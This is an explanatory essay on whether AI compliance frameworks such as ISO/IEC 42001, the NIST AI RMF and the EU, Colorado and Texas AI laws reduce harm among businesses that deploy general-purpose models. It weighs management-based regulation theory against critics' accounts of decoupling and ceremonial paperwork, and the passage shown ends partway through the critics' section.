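# Do compliance frameworks adopted by businesses that deploy general-purpose AI models reduce harm?

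## What businesses that deploy AI models are asked to do

Compliance frameworks for artificial intelligence are standards, guidelines and legal schemes that set out how an organisation should identify, control and record the risks of the AI systems it uses. The two best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, and the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Companies that train AI models can use both, and so can the much larger number of banks, hospitals, shops and town halls that buy access to a general-purpose model instead of training their own. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and firms build it into many products. The usual example is a large language model.

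Legislators have begun to write into law compliance frameworks for businesses that deploy AI models. Some places require businesses to adopt one, and others let businesses that have adopted one use that as a defence in court. People disagree about whether adoption makes harms fewer or milder. Some expect the frameworks to prevent harm, some expect them to produce mainly documents, and some think the safeguards that matter are those put in place by the companies that train the models. It helps to know what the frameworks require of a business before weighing these views.

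### One retailer and its suppliers

A hypothetical furniture retailer in the Netherlands sells online across Europe and ships to customers in Colorado and Texas. It wants an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. It employs no AI researchers, so it depends on other firms.

The developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model and supplies it to others, usually over the internet for a fee per use. It decides what data the model is trained on, which requests the model refuses, and when a new version replaces the old one. A software supplier then turns the model into a customer-service product and sells it. The supplier writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to order databases, and adds filters and logs. The retailer is the deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own work or services. It decides which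 returns-policy pages the assistant may use, whether the assistant may issue a refund or only explain one, and whether any employee reads the conversations.

This sequence of firms, each controlling part of the final system, is called the value chain. Suppose the assistant tells a customer they can have a refund that the retailer's terms exclude. The fault may lie in the model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, in an outdated copy of the terms that the supplier loaded, or in the retailer's decision to let the assistant answer questions about money without a human check. Often all three contribute, so people dispute which firm in the chain can control the risk.

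The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes "providers" of AI systems from "deployers" of them. A system here means the finished assistant, not the model inside it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. The definition also covers an organisation that has a system developed for it. A retailer that hires two programmers to connect a bought-in model to its website is therefore a provider, even though it did not train the model. It is also a deployer, because it uses the assistant. If the retailer instead runs a supplier's finished product unmodified, the supplier is the provider and the retailer is only a deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give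 a final interpretation of the Act.

In *AI Act Chatbot*, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, RTR, analysed how the AI Act applies to its own public chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about the Act using an unmodified model from the French developer Mistral and a store of reference texts. RTR concluded that it was both provider and deployer of the chatbot but not a provider of the underlying model, and that the chatbot was not "high-risk", the Act's label for systems in sensitive uses.

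A firm's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. Providers must design an assistant so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. RTR, writing before the marking duty applied, judged that it could not add a technical watermark without disproportionate effort. A furniture shop that builds its own assistant faces the same problem with less legal help. If it buys a finished product instead, both duties stay with the supplier. The Act's transparency duties for deployers cover matters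 such as deepfakes and emotion recognition, and barely apply to an ordinary customer-service tool.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it prescribes processes rather than a level of performance. It has the same structure as older ISO standards for quality and information security, so a firm already certified to one of them will find much of it familiar.

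The retailer would first decide which parts of the business and which AI systems the management system covers. Top management then adopts an AI policy and gives named people responsibility for it. The firm chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, and decides how to treat the unacceptable ones. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. For the refund assistant, the risk assessment might record that wrong answers could lose the shop money and trust. The impact assessment would cover what happens to a customer who relied on a wrong answer, and whether customers with poor Dutch get worse answers than others.

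Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls that a firm can choose from to treat its risks. They fall into nine groups, covering policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and other affected parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Some are fairly concrete, such as keeping event logs, giving staff a way to report concerns, or having a plan for telling users about incidents. Others only call for a documented process. A firm does not have to apply all 38, but it writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the rest.

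The firm then monitors what it has decided to measure, and its internal auditors check at planned intervals whether practice matches the standard and the firm's own rules. Top management reviews the results, the firm corrects what has gone wrong, and the cycle repeats.

None of this sets a limit on how often the assistant may be wrong. An auditor can ask for measurements if the retailer sets itself a target of no more than one false refund promise in a thousand conversations. But if the retailer sets a lax target, or one about staff training instead, the auditor has little basis for objecting, provided the firm has followed its own method and can show the records. Defenders of management-system standards say this flexibility lets one standard serve both a hospital and a furniture shop. It also means two firms with the same certificate may run assistants of very different quality.

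Certification is a written finding by an outside auditor that an organisation meets a standard. ISO itself certifies nobody; private certification bodies do, and national accreditation bodies in turn check many of them. The firm pays for the audit, which comes in two stages:

- In stage 1 the auditor reads the documents (the scope, the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, the internal audit results) and judges whether the firm is ready for a full audit.
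- In stage 2 the auditor tests whether the firm does what its documents describe, by interviewing staff, sampling records and looking at controls in operation. The firm must correct any major failure before the certification body issues a certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment at the end. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence that certification bodies need for AI audits. An auditor who spends a few days at the retailer may read thirty of several hundred thousand conversations, and will not examine anything the firm has left outside the scope. A certificate held by the developer or the software supplier covers that company's own processes, not how the retailer has set up its assistant.

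### The NIST framework

The NIST framework covers many of the same topics but is less prescriptive. It is voluntary, shorter and free to read, and groups its recommendations under four functions.

*Govern* covers who in the organisation answers for AI risk, what its policies are, how staff raise problems, and how it handles third-party software and data. The other functions depend on it. Under *Map*, the firm describes the system in its setting, including its purpose, its users, the people it could affect and the ways it could fail. Under *Measure*, it tests and tracks the risks identified under *Map*, with numbers where possible. Under *Manage*, it ranks the risks, acts on them, prepares for incidents and, if necessary, switches the system off. NIST breaks the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes and expects firms to pick the ones that suit their situation.

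In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It names twelve risks. One is "confabulation", in which a model confidently presents false content, as the refund assistant did. Another concerns components supplied by third parties, and the retailer's assistant is built entirely from such components.

NIST has no audit or certification scheme for its framework, so firms declare for themselves that they follow it. Consultants will write an assessment for a fee, but it has no official standing. This makes the framework cheap to adopt, but outsiders, including researchers who want to compare adopters with other firms, cannot reliably tell who has adopted it.

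### What the law requires

Both frameworks are still voluntary for most deployers. Three laws come closest to making them mandatory, and legislators rewrote or postponed two of those laws in 2026.

The main duties for deployers in the EU stand in Article 26 of the AI Act, and they cover high-risk systems only. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring and education. A refund assistant is not on the list. If the same retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, however, Article 26 will apply to that tool. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision, sets out these duties:

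- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it;
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls that data;
- monitor the system, and if normal use may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities and suspend use;
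- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them;
- use the provider's information for any data protection impact assessment, and cooperate with the authorities.

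Public bodies must also check that the system is registered, and police forces need authorisation for certain searches by face or other biometric data.

These are operating duties, and Article 26 does not require a deployer to run a management system or obtain a certificate. The provider is responsible for the heavier work of risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, but a deployer can become the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel manager may do the last of these simply by using a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes and some technical access,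 unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exception gives many suppliers a reason to include such a clause.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under product-safety laws. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A retailer that buys its recruitment tool in the summer of 2027 could therefore use it for years without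 coming under Article 26, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The same regulation softened a duty that already applies to all deployers. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It now requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training course satisfies the new wording more easily than the old, whether or not staff learn from it.

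Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than Europe by making risk management itself a duty of deployers. It would have required businesses that used high-risk systems to have a risk-management policy and programme, and it named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a reasonable one. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge went on. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that repealed and re-enacted the 2024 provisions with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The law firm Constangy's commentary, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, describes the change as a move from a broad governance framework to notice, record-keeping and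 human review.

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer of such a tool must:

- notify people that it uses the tool;
- explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days;
- let the person correct wrong data;
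- offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output". These requirements are more specific than Article 26's description of human oversight.

Chat tools are exempt from the Colorado law if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The furniture shop's assistant easily meets the first condition, but the shop needs a written policy to meet the second. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI might delay them.

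Texas gives firms an incentive to follow a recognised framework, whereas Colorado had planned an obligation. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, has protected firms that follow one from liability in some cases. This protection is narrower than the general safe harbour that summaries sometimes describe. A court cannot find a firm liable for a violation that the firm discovers through an internal review if the firm "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework, which would presumably include ISO/IEC 42001. A firm that finds the violation through testing, or through a complaint from someone else, has the same protection without following any framework.

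The incentive looks weak for a second reason. Nearly every prohibition in the chapter that could apply to a private retailer depends on intent, such as building a system in order to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A retailer whose assistant misleads customers by accident breaks none of those rules. Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case, and firms have 60 days after notice to fix a violation. Firms are also presumed to have used reasonable care. Violations that cannot be fixed carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each, so the defence has some value, but a cautious retailer would have little to fear without it.

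Narrower rules exist for single uses, such as New York City's requirement of bias audits for automated hiring tools.

### From adoption to less harm

For a framework to reduce harm, a firm must adopt it and, as a result, put safeguards in place. Safeguards are concrete measures, such as access limits or human checks. They must then change how the system or the people around it behave, and that change must lead to less harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so less harm can mean fewer harmful events or milder ones.

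In the retailer's case, the chain might begin with the board approving an AI policy and a risk assessment flagging false refund promises. The firm then stops the assistant from confirming any refund above €50 and sends those conversations to an employee, who catches the errors, so fewer customers lose money. The chain can break at any point. The €50 rule may be written in the policy but never built into the software. The employee may have four hundred conversations to review in a morning and approve them all. Or the check may work, but the serious harm may come from a risk nobody identified, such as the assistant revealing one customer's address to another. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice, or between practice and its intended result.

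The instruments described above act at different stages between adopting a framework and reducing harm. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework take effect when a firm adopts them, and they leave most of the choice of safeguards to the firm. Article 26 and the new Colorado law require particular safeguards directly, such as trained human reviewers and logs, rather than a management system. None of them sets a limit on harm. A count of certificates therefore measures only adoption and is little evidence of which safeguards firms use. Evidence that firms use safeguards is, in turn, little evidence that harm has fallen.

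Even good data on the last link can mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt a framework. Suppose 200 retailers use similar AI assistants. Half are careful firms that average 2 incidents a year each, where an incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The other half are careless and average 6. Careful firms are also more likely to adopt a framework, so 80 of the 100 adopters are careful, compared with only 20 of the 100 non-adopters.

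| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Incidents per firm if the framework does nothing | Incidents per firm if it prevents a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 80 | 20 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Non-adopters | 20 | 80 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Gap | | | 2.4 | 3.1 |

If the framework does nothing at all, adopters still have 2.4 fewer incidents each, or 46% fewer. That gap is a selection effect: a difference that exists because safer organisations are the ones that choose to adopt. If the framework really does prevent a quarter of incidents among adopters, their average drops from 2.8 to 2.1. The drop of 0.7 is the treatment effect, the change in outcomes that adoption itself causes. The visible gap is the sum of the two:

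3.1 (observed gap) = 0.7 (treatment effect) + 2.4 (selection effect)

An analyst who simply compared the groups would credit the framework with a 60% reduction when the true figure is 25%. Such a comparison can also understate a framework's benefit, because adopters are told to keep logs and collect complaints, and so may record incidents that other firms never notice.

To separate the two effects, researchers need firms to adopt a framework for reasons unrelated to how careful they already are. Random assignment would be ideal but is hard to arrange for a whole management system. A legal mandate is more realistic because it pushes both careless and careful firms to adopt, and researchers can compare them with similar firms that fall just outside the law. Colorado's 2024 act would have begun to allow such a comparison in the summer of 2026. The Texas defence cannot easily replace it, since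 firms there still decide whether to follow a framework. The EU's high-risk duties require safeguards from deployers rather than a framework, and they will produce no outcome data before 2028.

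## The case that compliance frameworks prevent harm

The main argument for compliance frameworks is two decades older than the frameworks. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) asked what a government can do when it wants firms to cause less harm but does not know enough to tell them how. It can prescribe equipment, such as a certain filter on every chimney. It can limit results, such as the soot that leaves the chimney, and let firms choose how to comply. Or it can require firms to study their own hazards, plan precautions, check that the precautions work and keep records. They called this last approach management-based regulation.

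Rules that prescribe equipment suit an industry whose firms work in similar ways and change slowly, while rules that limit results suit harms that an inspector can measure cheaply. Neither works well when firms differ widely and the harm is hard to measure, and Coglianese and Lazer see this as the best case for requiring firms to plan. A firm knows its premises, staff and weak points better than an inspector does, and its managers may find their own rules more reasonable than rules from outside.

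Food safety is one of the main examples used to argue that compliance frameworks prevent harm. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped, and processing plants vary too much for one set of technical rules. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry processors to adopt a planning method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant works out where contamination could occur, sets limits at the points where it can control the hazard, monitors the process at those points, and corrects it when a reading falls outside the limits. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework follow much the same cycle.

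### When firms need a push

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm may not do all this unprompted, even when it would pay, because looking for problems costs money and the firm cannot know beforehand whether it will find anything worth the cost. Suppose a thorough review of the furniture retailer's assistant would cost €20,000, and managers see a 10% chance that it will turn up a fix worth €100,000 to the company. The expected gain of €10,000 is less than the cost, so they skip the review. If a rule requires the review and they find the fix, they will carry it out without further pressure.

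In general, let C be the cost of planning, M the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the gain it expects before it has planned. A firm plans voluntarily if E(M) is greater than C, and it carries out the plan voluntarily if M is greater than zero. That gives four situations:

| Does planning look worthwhile in advance? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
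|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer expected the bottom row to be the most common. They also noted a problem with the third row: if a regulator can make a firm act on whatever its planning uncovers, the firm has a reason not to look, or to hide what it finds. They cited a Massachusetts law as an example of the second row. It requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

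Voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework belong in the top row, so the theory supports them most clearly for harms that a firm has its own reasons to find and fix. A framework can widen that group a little, because a ready-made method lowers C and a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers raises the gain from planning. But if a harm falls on people who are neither customers nor likely to sue, the theory predicts little benefit without enforcement.

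### Applying the theory to AI

Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum later argued, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), that AI fits the theory's conditions. They compare fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which work only if the regulator knows where the road runs. Businesses use general-purpose models for an enormous range of tasks, and both the models and the tasks keep changing. Potentially harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. A clear rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, a ban on using race as an input does not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode.

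Rules that give firms flexibility in managing AI risks protect people only while someone oversees those firms. Coglianese and Crum would have the law require firms that develop or deploy risky AI to document its uses and goals, identify possible failures and harms, take precautions, check the results and revise. Regulators could inspect the records, and the requirements would become stricter as the potential damage grew. Fixed rules would remain for narrow, well-understood risks. For example, AI-assisted car brakes could face the same test as any other brakes, and a chatbot could be required to give details of a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm.

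Proponents of compliance frameworks draw their evidence from outside AI, citing lower toxic air pollution in US states that passed pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP food-safety rules. Coglianese and Lazer had earlier reported that the prevalence of *Salmonella* in US meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60% after HACCP, depending on the product, and that the combined incidence of seven bacterial foodborne illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. They warned that such before-and-after comparisons leave out other possible causes. Toxic emissions in Massachusetts, which had a planning programme, fell by 87% in the 1990s, but many other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

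This evidence also concerns legal duties, most of them enforced by government inspectors, so it applies less to a retailer that adopts a standard by choice.

### What the publishers and certifiers claim

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes AI risk management as "a path to minimize potential negative impacts". NIST, which sells no certificates, expects users to gain better processes, clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system, and more awareness of risks. It left to future work any evaluation of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it warned that using the framework alone will not give an organisation the right incentives. NIST is now revising version 1.0, according to its resource page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

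ISO/IEC (2023) advertise their international standard in similar terms. They list its benefits as a framework for managing risk and opportunities, a way to demonstrate responsible use, "traceability, transparency and reliability", and cost savings. Reliability is the closest of these to a claim about harm, but the list includes no measurement of it.

Certification bodies make stronger claims, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, by the Norway-based certifier DNV, argues that a structured approach forces a business to "think before you act", and presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundation for safe and reliable AI. It also advertises DNV's training and certification services, which it says 80,000 companies use across all standards. DNV's British competitor BSI tells customers that the standard helps them improve the quality, security and reliability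 of their AI applications. BSI also sells courses on the standard, pre-audit assessments and audits.

According to the AI Standards Hub, BSI held 16 in-depth interviews with compliance officers, engineers and others at organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. People who run a management system can explain well how it changed their work, but they also have reasons to think their effort was worthwhile. Interviews with adopters alone also cannot show what would have happened without the standard.

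### The same model in two businesses

The same general-purpose model can be far riskier in one business than in another. Suppose an advertising agency and a medical clinic use the same model, and 1% of its answers contain a serious mistake in both places. At the agency, a copywriter reads each draft and throws out the bad ones, so a mistake usually wastes a few minutes. At the clinic, the model answers patients' questions about their medicines at night, and a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone else sees the answer.

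The developer may be able to tell from a clinic's requests that the customer works in medicine. It usually cannot tell whether a nurse checks the answers, whether the patients are children, or what the patients do next. NIST notes that developers often lack information about what others will do with their systems. The clinic has this information or can get it from its staff, and it can act on what it knows, for example by sending every question about doses to a nurse.

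A clinic can have access to the information without anyone there having thought about it. NIST also points out that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. Supporters therefore want an assessment to be required, so that someone at the clinic has to consider what happens if a patient believes a wrong answer.

### From an inventory to a working safeguard

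The furniture retailer would begin with an inventory of its AI tools, because it cannot control tools it does not know about. The list might include the customer assistant, a program that writes product descriptions and a free chatbot that the personnel department uses, without the managers' knowledge, to summarise job applications. The retailer would then carry out an impact assessment to judge who each tool could hurt, how badly and how often. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The retailer might find that the product descriptions pose little risk, but that false refund promises and the handling of job applications need attention.

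Each serious risk gets a named owner. Without one, the customer-service manager and the software supplier may each assume that the other is watching for false promises. NIST also wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, which matters when a precaution costs money. The owner of the refund risk can limit the assistant to explaining the returns policy, forbid it to promise refunds, and require it to pass disputes to an employee.

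Once the assistant is running, the retailer monitors it by sampling conversations and recording complaints. If the samples show that the assistant is still quoting last year's returns period, the owner has the old page removed, contacts the customers who received the wrong answer and checks a new sample. If the errors continue, someone has the authority and technical means to switch it off.

Limits on use are the part of this sequence that is easiest to document without enforcing. NIST asks for a system's scope to be "specified and documented", and a paragraph in a policy can satisfy that wording, but customers benefit only if someone also changes the assistant's permissions. By contrast, NIST asks for mechanisms for switching a system off to be "in place and applied".

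### How much harm safeguards could prevent

The amount of harm prevented could depend heavily on whether a business puts safeguards into practice. Suppose a retailer's AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain a harmful error. Limiting the topics the assistant may discuss removes 40% of these errors, leaving 600. Human review then catches half of the rest before they do damage, leaving 300. If the retailer adopts a policy but neither limits the topics nor reviews the answers, all 1,000 errors remain.

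The general formula is:

H = N × p × (1 − c₁e₁) × (1 − c₂e₂) × … × s

Here H is the total harm, N the number of conversations, p the share that would contain a harmful error without safeguards, and s the average severity of the errors that get through. Each safeguard has a coverage c, the share of cases in which it operates, and an effectiveness e, the share of the remaining errors it stops when it does operate. With full coverage, and with each error counting as one unit of harm, the example becomes:

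100,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 300

A policy that nobody puts into practice has zero coverage, so it leaves H unchanged. Partial coverage is probably more common. If the supplier builds the topic limit into the website but forgets the phone app, and half the conversations take place in the app, the limit removes only 20% of errors. That leaves 800 errors before review and 400 after.

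Safeguards can also overlap. The topic limit may remove the blatant errors that reviewers would have caught. If reviewers then catch only a quarter of the remaining, subtler errors, 450 get through instead of 300. The 40% and 50% figures are assumptions, and real reviewers may do much better or worse.

A rule can reduce harm by much more than it reduces the number of errors. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 errors cost a customer €10 each and the other 50 are false promises about expensive sofas that cost €500 each. The total loss is €34,500. A rule that stops only the 50 sofa errors cuts the number of errors by 5% but the loss by 72%. Impact assessments should be a good way to find such rules, since they cover how bad each failure would be as well as how often it happens.

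The framework's effect includes only safeguards that the firm would not have adopted without it. If the retailer had already planned to limit the topics, it would have had 600 errors without the framework. In that case, the framework prevented 300 errors, even though the firm recorded 700 fewer.

### What would count against this view

If frameworks prevent harm in the way supporters describe, firms that adopt one should have more working safeguards than similar firms that do not. A researcher could check this without data on harm. If adopters' AI assistants have the same permissions and get as little review as other firms' assistants, adoption has not added the safeguards that the supporters' explanation depends on.

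If compliance frameworks prevent harm, harm should fall at firms that adopt them relative to similar firms that don't, and not merely over time. The clearest evidence against this claim would be a legal mandate, enforced by inspectors, that left harm no lower at the firms it covered than at comparable firms it didn't. The closest existing comparisons are studies of certification in workplace safety and cybersecurity.

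The theory also predicts where the benefit will be larger. Voluntary adoption should reduce errors that cost the firm money more than it reduces harm to outsiders, such as job applicants who are rejected by a biased tool and never learn why. Auditors should prevent more harm by testing systems than by reading policies. Frameworks for deployers should reduce harms that depend on how a business uses a model more than harms from faults that appear in every use.

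A fair test counts the results of every firm that adopts a framework, including those that implement it badly. Supporters could explain away a failure on any of these tests by saying that the firm did not really implement the framework. That reply makes sense when the question is whether a well-run framework can work, but it does not help a legislator deciding whether to require one, because some of the firms covered by the law will implement it half-heartedly.

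### The answer to the charge of bureaucracy

Supporters accept that frameworks can turn into form-filling. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write plans only for show. They propose audits by regulators or other outsiders who can see how the system was trained and how it operates. On this view, some paperwork is necessary because auditors cannot check unrecorded decisions, and a retailer that keeps no logs cannot know whether its error rate is 1% or 5%.

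Coglianese and Lazer argue that where uniform technical rules and measurable limits are not feasible, a duty to plan need not work perfectly to be worth having. Early compliance with HACCP, for example, was often poor. When the Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. But *Salmonella* fell over roughly the same period, so a supporter can argue that even patchy planning helps.

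That argument has a weakness, because the department not only required plans but also tested for *Salmonella*, set limits on it, and kept inspectors at the plants it oversaw. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error limits and provides no resident inspectors. Coglianese and Lazer themselves expected private auditors to be somewhat more lenient than government inspectors, because auditors have clients to satisfy.

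## The case that compliance frameworks mostly produce paperwork

A retailer can show its AI policy to customers, insurers and judges whether or not anyone changes the website assistant. Critics of compliance frameworks start from this point. Their main source is *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations have so many offices, programmes and written procedures that bear little relation to their daily work.

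Meyer and Rowan argued that many formal procedures exist because people expect a proper organisation to have them, not because they coordinate work, which was the usual explanation. An organisation without them looks negligent, however well it does its work. Their examples include the no-smoking sign, which helps protect an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Managers whose plans fail can also point to an economic analysis that nobody read as proof that they were prudent. An AI impact assessment could similarly make the furniture retailer look prudent after its assistant has misled a customer.

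General rules often fit particular work badly. Suppose the retailer's policy requires an employee to check every answer about money, and 4,000 such questions arrive over a sale weekend. Customers would wait for days if managers enforced the policy, and the firm would look careless if they withdrew it, so the easiest course is to keep it and let staff handle the questions as best they can. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers then have a reason not to inspect the work closely, because an inspection would expose the gap between the policy and what staff do. Outsiders often go along with this, as when boards and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value.

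Meyer and Rowan expected compliance to be less ceremonial where customers can judge the product for themselves, as they can with a car. A customer soon notices if an AI assistant gives the wrong delivery date, but a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the tool that ranked the applications was fair. On this theory, frameworks should be most ceremonial in sensitive uses such as recruitment, where legislators most want them to work.

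### Rules that people ignore and rules that do not work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. Suppose the retailer's personnel department uses a general-purpose model to rank applicants, and the firm's policy says that a recruiter must review each ranking. If the recruiter clicks "approve all", there is a gap between policy and practice. But the recruiter may read every application carefully after seeing the model's ranking, and still nearly always agree with it. The firm has then followed its policy, but a biased ranking still decides who gets an interview, so there is a gap between means and ends.

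Bromley and Powell consider the gap between means and ends the more common and more consequential of the two. It is also harder for an auditor to find, because the records show that the reviews took place. They expect organisations with this gap to build increasingly complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. At the retailer, each embarrassing hiring decision might lead to another form or committee, occupying people who could have tested the rankings instead.

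Neither gap requires bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. A topic limit could likewise fail to reach the retailer's phone app without anyone intending it.

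### Why firms and auditors prefer documents

The accounting scholar Michael Power described auditing as a ritual of verification. He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations rearrange themselves to give auditors something to check.

Auditors have an incentive to check a company's documents instead of its AI system's behavior, because documents take much less time to check. An auditor can read a ten-page AI policy in an hour and say whether it contains what the standard requires. But if 1% of the conversations with a retailer's AI assistant contain a harmful error, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 74% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and needs to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor may also not know the retailer's terms well enough to judge whether a refund promise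 was wrong.

Customers also push suppliers toward paperwork. A large company that buys from hundreds of suppliers can't test all their AI tools, so its purchasing department may put a question about ISO/IEC 42001 on a form, which the supplier can answer with a certificate. Employing someone to review conversations is a monthly expense, and the supplier may have no place on the form to report it. Firms may not produce even the paperwork if nobody asks for it. For example, few New York employers have posted the bias audits that the city requires.

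Prevented harm is also very hard to observe. If a firm averages one serious incident a year and a new safeguard halves that rate, the chance of a year without any rises from 37% to 61%, assuming incidents occur independently. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. A manager who wants to keep funding it has little to show the board, while a manager responsible for certification can show a certificate.

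These incentives make the critics' account plausible, but they do not show how often firms give in to them. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, an essay that looks back at his book of the same name, wrote that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that auditing had grown outside Britain too. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argued that keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing such records, which helps explain why auditing persists and spreads. But he added that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may even add value.

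### Judges who accept the policy as proof

Paperwork becomes more attractive if it also protects a firm in court. It can gain that power when employers develop their own idea of what complying with a law looks like and judges gradually adopt it, a process the sociologist Lauren Edelman called "legal endogeneity". *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this theory on 1,024 US federal court opinions about job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies that an employer had not discriminated.

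In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to see which side won. They counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. In one harassment case, the employer's policy told the employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

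Their regression implies that each policy a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of at least a partial win by about two thirds, while each policy a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as an approved one, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many policies as they examined and approved. By the end of the 1990s, about a third of opinions contained some deference.

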